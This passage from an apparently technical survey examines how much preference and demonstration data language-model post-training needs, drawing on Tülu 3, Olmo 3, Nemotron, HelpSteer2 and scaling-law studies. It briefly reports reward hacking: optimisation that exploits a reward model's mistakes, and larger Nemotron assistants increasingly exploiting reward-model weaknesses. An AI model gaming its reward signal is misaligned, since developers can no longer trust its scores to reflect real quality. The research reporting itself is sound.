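This gives developers a rule for how hard to optimise. If K is well below log M, they are not using all the information in their comparisons, and once K is well above it, further optimisation can only exploit the reward model's mistakes. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 raises the KL that the data can support by log 500, or about 6.2.

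To test the prediction, the MIT researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each proxy then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers recorded the highest gold score it reached and fitted the curve a + b√(log M). With error-free labels, the curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation for each proxy size. A straight line in M explained only 57 per cent for the smallest proxy.

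An ordinary logarithmic curve fitted nearly as well as the square-root form. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, they explained 99.0 and 99.2 per cent of the variation respectively, and the test could not distinguish them. When the researchers added random errors to the labels, which reversed about a third of them, the ordinary logarithm fitted this proxy slightly better. The square-root form had a clear advantage only for the two larger proxies with error-free labels.

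Either way, returns diminish severely. As the number of comparisons M grows from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55. If the law continued to hold, another rise of the same size would require about 1.2 billion comparisons in total.

Every prompt in the experiment supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gain from larger datasets may have come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. The researchers also used no human labels, and they only chose among or reweighted an existing assistant's answers rather than training an assistant. The rule for K is hard to apply directly to reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same quality.

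### From a better reward model to a better assistant

Two studies in 2024 followed the whole process, from training assistants on preference data to testing them on ordinary benchmarks. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started with Tülu 2 13B, an assistant that had only been through SFT, and used DPO to train it separately on each of 14 preference datasets. The table shows the average score across six kinds of ability for some of these datasets.

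| Preference data | Source of the judgements | Comparisons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | Votes on web forums | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | Votes on web forums | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| Nectar | Models | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Models | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | People | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |

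A dataset's size is a poor guide to its value here. HelpSteer did as well as HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the comparisons, and UltraFeedback did better than datasets eight times its size. In both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the judges graded qualities such as helpfulness separately, and the dataset's makers or users averaged the grades. Training on the Chatbot Arena votes made the assistant much less safe, which lowered its average score. The best datasets raised instruction following and truthfulness by more than eight points each, but none changed factual knowledge by as much as one point.

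The researchers then trained four reward models, two on UltraFeedback alone and two on a larger mix of six datasets, and used each to train the same assistant with PPO. The third column below shows how much the average score on tests with long answers rose when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the original assistant. The last three columns give scores after PPO training.

| Reward model | Data | Gain from best of 16 | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Average, all tests |
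|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B | Mix | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B | UltraFeedback | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B | Mix | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback was much better than the 13B one at picking the better answer, but the assistant it produced was only 0.6 points better on average. Most of that gain came from school mathematics. Adding more kinds of comparison to the 13B reward model's training data improved its choices but made the trained assistant slightly worse. The exception is the last row, where combining the larger reward model with the larger data mix raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by five points, although the average fell.

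Reward models may help less in training than in choosing answers partly because of the prompts used. When Ivison and colleagues trained with questions from GSM8K's training set, the 70B reward models gave their largest gains, and the best assistant's score on the GSM8K test rose from 46 to 62 per cent. But this approach did not improve general ability, as adding mathematics and coding prompts to the UltraFeedback prompts lowered the overall average with all four reward models.

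Also, with longer training, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while GSM8K and IFEval scores fell. Overoptimization would look like this to a developer with no gold score, and one who watched only the AlpacaEval win rate would have kept training.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data. They used each to train a 9-billion-parameter assistant with PPO, sampling several answers to every prompt. They averaged the assistants' scores across five tests of mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge.

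| Reward model | Answers per prompt | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.2 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model added about a point, again in reasoning. But on AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers, the smaller reward model produced the better assistant. Hou and colleagues suggest that a larger reward model may overfit the noise in human preferences, noise that is absent from mathematics problems with definite answers.

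They also collected more than 200,000 prompts for the reinforcement-learning stage. The reward rose throughout training, but scores on mathematics and coding rose quickly at first and then barely moved. The researchers conclude that adding prompts brings no significant improvement. But they tracked assistants during training instead of training separate ones on, say, 50,000 and 200,000 prompts. The later prompts were therefore used only on an assistant that had already drifted far from its starting point.

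The reward model itself improved with more prompts. For a fixed total number of worked solutions to mathematics problems, spreading them over more problems gave better results than collecting more solutions to each, and accuracy was still improving at the full 11,000 problems. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend using as many varied prompts as possible to train the reward model and a moderate number of good ones to train the assistant.

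The largest assistant tested, with 200 billion parameters, improved least. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, its average gain on reasoning tests was 1.9 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter assistant. The larger assistant started with better answers, and a reward model about a sixth of its size may not have distinguished reliably between them.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell noticeably when the researchers raised the share of newly collected training data from 10 to 20 or 50 per cent. They attribute this to a shortage of good prompts. Since they were selecting data, the larger shares probably included more of the weaker prompts, and the result does not rule out gains from adding more prompts as good as those in the first 10 per cent.

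### Prompts, pairs and training settings in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 tried to improve DPO's results by changing the comparisons. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one.

Enlarging the dataset with new prompts noticeably raised several scores. Adding comparisons without adding prompts did not raise the average and slightly lowered the scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and a reading test. This agrees with the reward-model result from Hou's team.

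Prompts that the assistant had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than the same number of prompts reused from SFT, although the best mix contained both. The average score was also higher when the data included on-policy answers, sampled from the SFT model itself, than when other models wrote all the answers.

Together, these choices make less difference than one might expect. The team published results for 14 mixes, whose average scores ranged from 60.54 to 62.27. That range is wider than the 0.3-point difference the team had seen between random seeds in SFT, but most neighbouring mixes score too close together to rank. The final 8B mix, with 271,409 comparisons, beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points, and the 70B mix beat it by 3.3.

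Training settings could matter more than the data. In an earlier search, the team used UltraFeedback to train an SFT model whose average score was 55.7. One pass of a version of DPO that adjusts for answer length raised the average to 57.3, while three passes with otherwise identical settings lowered it to 53.4. Both runs used the same comparisons, yet the difference of about four points is more than twice the range across the 14 mixes. A poor result from a larger preference set may therefore be due only to overtraining.

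### Contrast between answers in Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues first tried to improve on the OLMo 2 preference data by using better models to write the answers. This brought no gain, likely because strong models give similar answers, which leaves DPO little difference to learn from. The team did better when they made sure the rejected answer was clearly worse. They combined pairs that GPT judged with pairs that simply matched a strong model's answer with a weak model's. The two kinds of pairs improved different skills and worked better together than either did alone.

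The team found that the ideal number of strong-and-weak pairs in a preference set varied from task to task, so they tried different dataset sizes and learning rates together and kept the combination that did best on their development tests. They treat both as ways to control the total amount of optimisation. In DPO, adding comparisons also adds updates, so a dataset can become too large for a given learning rate even if every pair in it is good.

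Later work has tested how much preference data developers need if they choose the pairs whose answers differ most in quality. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) ranks 16,500 pairs by how much better the preferred answer is on several qualities, including the coherence of its reasoning. DPO on the top 1,000 pairs improved the model, and training on the top 5,000 worked about as well as training on the full set, and in some settings better.

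Using answers from a wider variety of models may also help. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the prompts of an OLMo 2 preference set but changed which models wrote the answers. Answers from one strong and one weak model raised the average over seven benchmarks by 0.55 per cent, while answers from many such pairs raised it by 1.45 per cent. Much of the larger gain came from a single benchmark.

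### When the worst answer is too bad

If contrast helps, the obvious way to build a pair is to sample many answers from the assistant, score them, and match the best with the worst. Developers commonly sample five. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether sampling more would produce better pairs by increasing the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 200. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and four versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

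The extra sampling did not help. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated for one model and eventually fell for the others, even though the reward model's score for the better answer in each pair rose.

To find out why, the researchers sampled 200 answers to each prompt and marked seven positions in the distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean μ, and the points one and two standard deviations σ on either side of the mean. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of positions and trained all four models on each dataset. Training worked best when the preferred answer came from the maximum or μ + 2σ and the rejected answer came from μ − 2σ rather than the minimum. For the Llama 3 assistant, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2 per cent, about three points higher than the usual method. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.6 per cent,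 so too little contrast between the two answers lowered the win rate far more than too much contrast did.

Xiao and colleagues tracked training loss for six kinds of answer pairs. Pairing the best answer with the worst gave the lowest loss but not the best assistant, and they suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 answers is probably an obvious failure that the assistant would seldom give, and learning to avoid it does little to improve ordinary answers. The Olmo 3 pairs also have high contrast, but their bad answers are typical of a weak model and so are more ordinary than the worst of 200.

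The researchers fix this by taking the best answer in the whole sample as the preferred one and the worst of five random answers as the rejected one, however many they sample. With this change, performance improved as they sampled more answers, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but in a normal distribution it lies on average only about 1.2σ below the mean, while the worst of 200 lies about 2.7σ below. Avoiding the extreme therefore seems to matter more than choosing an answer at an exact position in the distribution.

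## Small human datasets and large synthetic ones in Nemotron

The developers of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 relied mainly on models to judge answers. The chip maker Nvidia took a middle course with its open Nemotron models, using a small number of careful human judgements to steer a much larger amount of synthetic data. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the method for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter assistant, released in June that year.

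### How much of the data people labelled

Nvidia used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half of them demonstrations and half comparisons from a dataset called HelpSteer2. It reports that over 98 per cent of its alignment data was synthetic, a figure that can be checked against the sizes of the training stages.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| SFT on code | about 800,000 |
| General SFT | 200,000 |
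| DPO | 160,000 |
| Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), three rounds | 300,000 |

If the sets do not overlap, they total 1.46 million examples, and the 20,000 human ones make up 1.4 per cent. The claim therefore holds, but only because of the 800,000 code examples, without which the human share would be about 3 per cent. The 20,000 also seems to leave out human work in existing public datasets, such as the reference answers to GSM8K and MATH problems, which Nvidia used to check its models' answers.

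### The generation loop

Nvidia produced the synthetic data in repeated rounds, while it was still pretraining the base model. Each round had five steps:

1. *Prompts.* A model proposes topics, writes questions and tasks about them, and then makes these more specific, because the first versions are usually very short. Nvidia gathered 3,000 topics, plus 12,000 keywords for Python problems and 17,000 for mathematics. It also added requests from real users.
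2. *Answers.* For demonstrations, a model writes three-turn conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. For comparisons, several models answer the same prompt.
3. *Scoring.* Where a prompt has a known answer or a checkable constraint, a program decides which answers are right. For most other prompts, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scores them.
4. *Filtering.* Nvidia drops conversations that score below a threshold. For DPO, it keeps only pairs whose preferred answer is good in itself.
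5. *A new generator.* Nvidia trains the latest version of its base model on the data, and the resulting assistant writes the answers in the next round.

The first generator was Mixtral 8x7B, an open assistant from Mistral. The assistant trained on Mixtral's answers outperformed it, and Nvidia concludes that "the teacher model does not impose a ceiling on the student model". But the student also started from a stronger base model, so pretraining explains at least part of its lead. The loop doesn't show that a model could keep improving by learning only from its own answers.

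In early rounds, a general language model judged the comparisons. Nvidia replaced it with the reward model after testing both on the hardest chat pairs in RewardBench. The reward model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time and the language model 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. That language model must have been fairly weak, since three versions of GPT-4 scored between 70 and 75 per cent on the same pairs. Still, about 10,000 human-rated pairs gave the reward model a clear advantage over all of them.

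Mixtral's answers to the synthetic prompts earned higher helpfulness scores on average than its answers to real users' requests, which suggests that the synthetic prompts were easier.

### Scores after each stage

Nvidia tested the assistant after every stage of training. IFEval scores here are the share of prompts on which the assistant met every constraint.

| Test | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
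|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

Training on the code examples raised the HumanEval coding score from the base model's 57.3 to 70.7. General SFT then improved all the other scores, including MMLU by six points. Little of the MMLU gain is likely to come from new knowledge, because the base model had already scored 81.1 on MMLU with five worked examples in its prompt.

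DPO changed little, while the first round of RPO, Nvidia's variant of DPO, raised the IFEval score by 16.5 points. DPO keeps widening the gap between two answers even when they are nearly equally good, whereas RPO aims for a gap that matches the difference in their reward scores. If the scores differ by 0.2, RPO trains towards a 55 per cent preference for the better answer, and if they differ by 3, towards 95 per cent. This uses more of the information in each synthetic comparison. However, the RPO set was also nearly twice as large as the DPO set and less strictly filtered, so the algorithm may not account for the whole gain.

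The second and third rounds, which appear to have reused the same 300,000 comparisons, added much less. As with Tülu 3, the IFEval gain is probably inflated, because Nvidia built its synthetic constraints from the test's own templates.

Trained annotators also compared the final assistant's responses to 136 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model from November 2023. Nemotron won 28.2 per cent of the comparisons, tied 46.6 per cent and lost 25.2 per cent. With so few prompts, a three-point lead doesn't show which assistant was better.

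### HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia collected its human judgements. The dataset has 10,681 prompts, nearly all from conversations that ChatGPT users shared, with two answers to each. Annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The ten thousand comparisons required many more individual assessments. About 1,000 annotators took part, and at least three rated each answer. When their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the answer, and the team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best. The team therefore kept about 64,000 assessments, each with five ratings, for the final 21,362 answers. The team and its contractor, Scale AI, discarded roughly half of all annotations, so annotators probably made about twice as many assessments as the team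 kept.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For helpfulness, it was 0.465 at first. Clearer guidelines, quality checks and the removal of unreliable annotators raised it to 0.706, and dropping the answers that people still disagreed about raised it to 0.791. The last step raises kappa almost by definition. It also removes some pairs on which people's tastes differ, so a reward model trained on the rest learns from unusually consistent preferences.

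To test the dataset, the team trained the base model Llama 3 70B on each of four sets of human judgements. They also trained Nvidia's 340B base model on HelpSteer2. The last column covers test pairs from older preference datasets, which RewardBench reports separately.

| Base model | Training data | RewardBench | Hard chat pairs | Older preference sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer | 66.1 | 59.7 | 67.7 |
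| Llama 3 70B | HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 54.6 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open Assistant | 79.1 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 80.3 | 66.5 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | HelpSteer2 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 67.4 |

The 340B model had the highest score on RewardBench at the time. The comparison with the first HelpSteer is the most informative because that dataset is similar in size to HelpSteer2, but had only one annotator per answer and took all its answers from a single 43-billion-parameter model. HelpSteer2 raised accuracy on RewardBench by almost 23 points without more comparisons. It gave no advantage on the older preference sets, where all five models scored between 66 and 69.

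### Why ten thousand pairs could be enough

A large base model can already represent much of what separates a correct answer from a wrong one. To turn it into a reward model, the researchers replace its last layer with one that outputs five numbers and fine-tune it to match the annotators' ratings. Training mainly has to teach the model which of its existing distinctions matter to people, which may take far fewer examples than teaching the distinctions themselves.

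Each pair also provides more information than a simple choice of the better answer, which supplies at most one bit. Its ten ratings on a five-point scale could supply up to 23 bits, but the real amount is much lower because helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. Wang and colleagues argue that separate ratings also stop the model from confusing quality with length, since it has to predict its own score for verbosity.

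Ratings are also more useful for filtering. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 2 on another. A model trained on ratings puts all its scores on one scale, so Nvidia could apply a single threshold to hundreds of thousands of conversations. The experiments don't separate these explanations from each other or from the effect of cleaner labels.

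The team then trained the Llama 3 70B base model with SFT on 100,000 conversations, and used the 70B reward model to train it further by different methods. They used about 1 per cent of the 10 million examples Meta had used for its own Llama 3 70B assistant. On each measure, at least one of the resulting assistants matched or beat Meta's, but none did so on every measure. The one with the best MT-Bench score beat Meta's on that test, 8.28 to 8.16, but scored lower on AlpacaEval 2, 29.9 to 34.4.

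The 1 per cent figure also excludes the training of the models that wrote the conversations. About 93 per cent of the 100,000 conversations were synthetic, mostly from Mixtral and an earlier Nemotron assistant. The SFT model scored 7.96 on MT-Bench when trained on the synthetic set and 6.75 when trained on 56,000 conversations written by volunteers. That 1.21-point difference is much larger than the 0.32 points the best preference method then added.

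### Tens of millions of examples

Nvidia used many more synthetic examples for its later models. For the family described in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), it produced 33 million and started from Meta's finished Llama 3 assistants instead of base models.

| Kind of example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22,066,397 | 66.8% |
| Coding | 10,108,883 | 30.6% |
| Science | 708,920 | 2.1% |
| Instruction following | 56,339 | 0.17% |
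| Chat | 39,792 | 0.12% |
| Safety | 31,426 | 0.10% |

About 3.9 million of these, or 12 per cent, contain a long chain of reasoning before the answer. The others teach the model to answer directly when a user turns reasoning off. The total is a count of answers, and one problem can have many. For instance, about 488,000 Python solutions cover fewer than 29,000 programming questions, or about 17 per question.

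Chat makes up about one example in 800, but the 49-billion-parameter model became much better at it through reinforcement learning. Nvidia trained the model on prompts from HelpSteer2, using a reward model to score its answers, and its score on Arena-Hard rose from 69.1 to 88.1. The number of examples in each category is therefore a poor guide to where a behaviour came from.

*Llama-Nemotron* also reports that coding scores rose without levelling off as Nvidia increased the number of coding examples with reasoning from 25,000 to 736,000. However, the largest gains came when the team concentrated on harder problems before returning to the full set. Because difficulty changed along with quantity, we can't tell how much scores would have risen from adding more data of the same kind.

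By December 2025, reasoning had become the norm. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes SFT on more than 18 million examples, with the reasoning removed from a random 10 per cent. Nvidia chose the size of each dataset by estimating how much data a model needed to do its best on that task alone, and repeated the smaller sets many times. In effect, Nvidia judged separately for each skill when more data would stop helping, but it does not publish the curves behind those judgements.

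*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes a 550-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, lists 3.7 million mathematics examples, 3.5 million for competitive programming, 1.2 million for chip design, and some smaller sets. Models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, MiniMax and other companies wrote most of the answers. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning came out in August 2026, and its model card, reproduced in Interfaze's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B BF16*, recommends it for further post-training by others.

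### Copying a model and learning from people

These datasets contain millions of examples but far fewer human judgements. Suppose people judge 10,000 pairs, a reward model learns from those judgements, and an assistant trained with the reward model writes a million demonstrations. If a second assistant trained on the demonstrations keeps improving until it has seen all million, the curve shows how many examples it takes to copy the first assistant. It does not show that good behaviour requires a million human judgements, because the first assistant learned it from 10,000.

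The human count can also understate how much a model relies on human data. OpenAI, DeepSeek and the other companies whose models wrote Nvidia's answers used human data of their own, and a model trained on those answers benefits from it indirectly. The same problem applies to Skywork's 26 million comparisons, which rest on about 100,000 human judgements.

A plateau is also ambiguous, since it may mean either that the student has nothing left to learn or only that it has caught up with its teacher. In 2025, Nvidia's largest Llama-Nemotron model approached but did not exceed DeepSeek-R1's performance through SFT on R1's answers. After reinforcement learning, it outperformed R1 on graduate-level science questions. *Llama-Nemotron* says that copying a teacher limits how good the student can become, which seems to contradict Nvidia's claim of a year earlier. The difference may be because the 2024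 students also went through preference training, which taught them more than how to imitate the teacher.

The main reply to the copying argument is that filtering adds information the generator lacked. For the Llama-Nemotron mathematics data, Nvidia had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each problem 16 times and kept the solutions that reached the answer given on a mathematics forum. If a model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, 16 attempts will include at least one correct solution 99 per cent of the time. The student is then trained only on correct solutions, even though the teacher usually gets that problem wrong. The extra information comes from the forum's answers, which people supplied but which are not counted as annotation.

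Programs can provide such information without any human answer. For Nemotron 3 Nano, a proof checker confirmed 920,000 machine-written proofs, and Nvidia kept 300,000 of them. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's graphics-processor code, Nvidia ran several candidate programs and kept the fastest correct one. But some filters add no outside knowledge. When Nvidia could not extract an answer from the forum, it treated the model's most common answer as correct, so a mistake the model makes consistently would pass.

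The evidence that checking helps is strongest for reinforcement learning. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano further on its demonstrations, for up to about five passes, and compared this with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Reinforcement learning did as well or better in every area tested. By contrast, fine-tuning a Llama-Nemotron model on filtered answers did not improve it.

Nemotron 3 Ultra is a more direct test of copying. Nvidia trained more than ten specialist teachers, then had the main model, the student, write answers while the relevant teacher scored each token. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the student improved from 44.5 to 54.0, passing its teacher's 50.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it rose only from 25.6 to 26.7, while its teacher scored 32.1. According to Nvidia, the reasoning teacher had learned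 from additional data and followed lines of thought that the student rarely produced, so its scores could rarely reinforce them.

Open-ended conversation has no proof checker, so the filter is a reward model, which reproduces earlier human judgements and adds its own mistakes. Nvidia came to need more than ten thousand pairs to train one. It trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano on HelpSteer3, a successor to the ten-thousand-pair dataset, along with votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that as Nvidia's assistants grew larger, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, so Nvidia trained a larger one on more data.

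## How the size of the base model changes the returns

Most of the curves so far come from base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the best-known assistants are far larger. A larger base model might need less post-training data, because it has already learned more in pretraining. It might also gain more from each added example, as the largest reward model in *WorldPM* did on questions with a right answer. Both could be true of the same model, but the first would be a reason for a developer to collect less data and the second a reason to collect more.

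### A joint law for model size and fine-tuning data

At Google DeepMind, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, measured how model size and data combine. They pretrained models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters on text in two languages. They then fine-tuned the models on as many as 25 million examples of translation from English into German or Chinese, or up to 900,000 examples of news summarisation in several languages. Their results fit the law

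L = A / (X^α D^β) + E

where L is the loss on test data and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. X is either the number of parameters or the number of pretraining tokens, and each version has its own A and α. E is the floor that neither quantity can lower.

The effects of model size and data on loss multiply, so ten times as much data removes the same share of the loss above the floor at every model size. If the effects added, it would remove the same amount at every size. On English-to-German translation, the multiplicative formula predicted held-out results across model sizes with an average error of 0.0048, compared with 0.0079 for the additive one.

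The fitted values for that task, with every parameter trained, are A = 120,000, α = 0.52 and β = 0.15. The table shows the loss above the floor calculated from these values.

| Parameters | 100,000 examples | 1 million examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.446 | 0.316 | 0.130 |
| 2 billion | 0.311 | 0.220 | 0.091 |
| 16 billion | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.031 |

Doubling the model's size multiplies the loss above the floor by 2^−0.52, or 0.70. Getting the same reduction from data takes about 11 times as many examples, since 11^0.15 ≈ 2^0.52. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 examples therefore matches a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 million. By the same calculation, doubling the model's size has the same effect as using about 5 times as much data for English-to-Chinese translation and 7 times as much for summarisation. Doubling the pretraining text has the same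 effect as using only 2.3 to 2.6 times as much fine-tuning data on the three tasks.

Under this law, a larger model needs far less data to reach a given loss. Each tenfold increase in data also lowers its loss by less than it would a smaller model's, because there is less loss left to remove.

The factor of 11 may not apply to translation quality. When Zhang and colleagues varied model size for English-to-German with full fine-tuning, perplexity (which rises and falls with the loss) had a correlation of only −0.18 with an automatic quality score, where −1 would be a perfect match. The correlations for the other two tasks were −0.98 and −0.97, so the factors of 5 and 7 are safer guides to output quality.

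The comparison between amounts of pretraining text is also rougher than the one between model sizes, because it used unfinished versions of the 1-billion-parameter model, which the researchers acknowledge is not ideal, and the amount of text varied by a factor of only 3.4. They warn that larger and more varied pretraining data could matter more for creative writing than for translation or summarisation.

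The fine-tuning method also affects how much extra data helps compared with a larger base model. LoRA freezes the base model and trains a small set of added parameters, about 0.2 per cent as many as the base model has in the smallest case. With LoRA, β fell to between 0.025 and 0.081, so extra data helped less and the result depended more on the base model. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning narrowed considerably as the base models grew, which suggests that a larger model needs less changing to learn a task.

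### Accuracy from 7 to 70 billion parameters

Larger models seem to gain more from added data, as measured by accuracy. Raghavendra and colleagues extended their single-task experiments to the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and the 70B version of Llama 3, and fitted a power law to each set of scores. The table gives the predicted scores with 100 and 1,000 examples and the relative rise between them. The smaller model is 7B for Llama 2 and 8B for Llama 3.

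| Task and family | Smaller model | 70B model | Rise, smaller | Rise, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 2 | 10.5 to 15.2 | 43.6 to 60.9 | +46% | +40% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3 | 34.2 to 47.0 | 53.3 to 68.7 | +37% | +29% |
| Multi-hop questions, Llama 2 | 13.7 to 17.5 | 37.3 to 47.4 | +28% | +27% |
| Multi-hop questions, Llama 3 | 21.1 to 29.4 | 40.9 to 53.8 | +40% | +32% |
| Instruction following, Llama 2 | 27.4 to 34.9 | 46.3 to 60.4 | +27% | +30% |
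| Instruction following, Llama 3 | 46.9 to 55.6 | 55.9 to 67.9 | +19% | +21% |

The 70B model gains more points than the smaller one in every row (10 to 17, compared with 4 to 13). Raghavendra and colleagues describe the larger models' curves as bending upwards. But relative to its starting score, the 70B model improves more than the smaller one only at following instructions. In the other four rows, it gains more points because it starts from a higher score, even though that score grows by a slightly smaller factor.

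A third measure is the share of errors removed. On mathematics, going from 100 to 1,000 examples removes 19 per cent of the Llama 3 8B model's errors and 33 per cent of the 70B model's. Larger models therefore gain more from each example when the gain is measured in points or errors removed, but mostly not when it is measured as a ratio, and not when it is measured by loss in the DeepMind experiments.

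Larger base models clearly need fewer examples to reach a given score. According to the fitted curves, Llama 3 8B needs about 2,500 mathematics examples to match what Llama 3 70B scores after 100. Llama 2 7B can't match Llama 2 70B's score after 100 examples even with all 7,500, because its curve reaches only 21 per cent, about half the larger model's score.

Within the tested range, the curves for different model sizes do not cross. The curves for the small models from three families do not cross either, so the base model that was better at a task stayed better however much data the researchers added. A developer choosing between base models for a single task may therefore be able to rank them correctly from a small sample of data.

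The slopes are less reliable than the order. The researchers trained fewer 70B models because of the cost, and used larger batches for them. On 100 examples, a 70B model received about 19 updates and a smaller one 150. On 1,000 examples, the figures were 94 and 375. If 19 updates were too few, the 70B models' scores with 100 examples are too low and their gains from more data look too large.

Small models can also keep improving as the dataset grows. Wu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 examples chosen for coverage and depth. Scores rose with each increase in data at every model size, including for Qwen2-1.5B.

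### More tasks on a larger model

These experiments mostly added data for a task the model was already learning. Google's Flan project, an early large study of instruction data, instead varied the number of tasks. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) describes how the team fine-tuned versions of the PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on up to 1,800 language tasks. The team then tested them on tasks left out of training, including exam questions, reasoning puzzles and school mathematics in several languages.

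Adding parameters and adding tasks both improved the average score, and adding tasks kept helping well beyond the 62 used for an earlier Google model. For the 540-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning took only 0.2 per cent as much computation as pretraining, so at that scale training on more tasks takes far less computation than training a larger model.

Changing the base model without enlarging it also helped. Google briefly continued pretraining the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, training it to fill in missing text as well as predict the next word. Wei and Tay report that combining this extra pretraining with training on the Flan tasks worked better than either alone. However, the tests mostly have definite answers, so they provide little evidence of how these models would do as general assistants.

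### The same demonstrations on different base models

Tülu 3 includes a comparison that is closer to how developers build assistants now. Lambert and colleagues trained each of four base models on their full set of 939,344 demonstrations and tested them on mathematics.

| Base model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 56.4 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4 | 79.2 |
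| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 76.2 |

Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly nine times as large as Llama 3.1 8B, scored 22 points higher on MATH with the same demonstrations. But a Qwen model similar in size to the 8B model scored 18 points higher than it, and the version of Qwen with extra mathematics in its pretraining beat Llama 3.1 70B. Removing all 334,000 mathematics demonstrations lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 8 points. What a base model learned in pretraining can evidently matter as much as its size, and more than hundreds of thousands of later examples.

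The four scores show each model's final performance but not how much it gained from the data. The next table shows how much the scores of Llama models at two sizes rose when the Tülu 3 mix replaced the team's older Tülu 2 demonstrations.

| Test | 8B | Gain | 70B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.4 to 76.2 | 15.8 | 83.2 to 91.1 | 7.9 |
| HumanEval | 66.9 to 86.2 | 19.3 | 86.8 to 92.9 | 6.1 |
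| IFEval | 42.3 to 72.8 | 30.5 | 57.7 to 82.1 | 24.4 |
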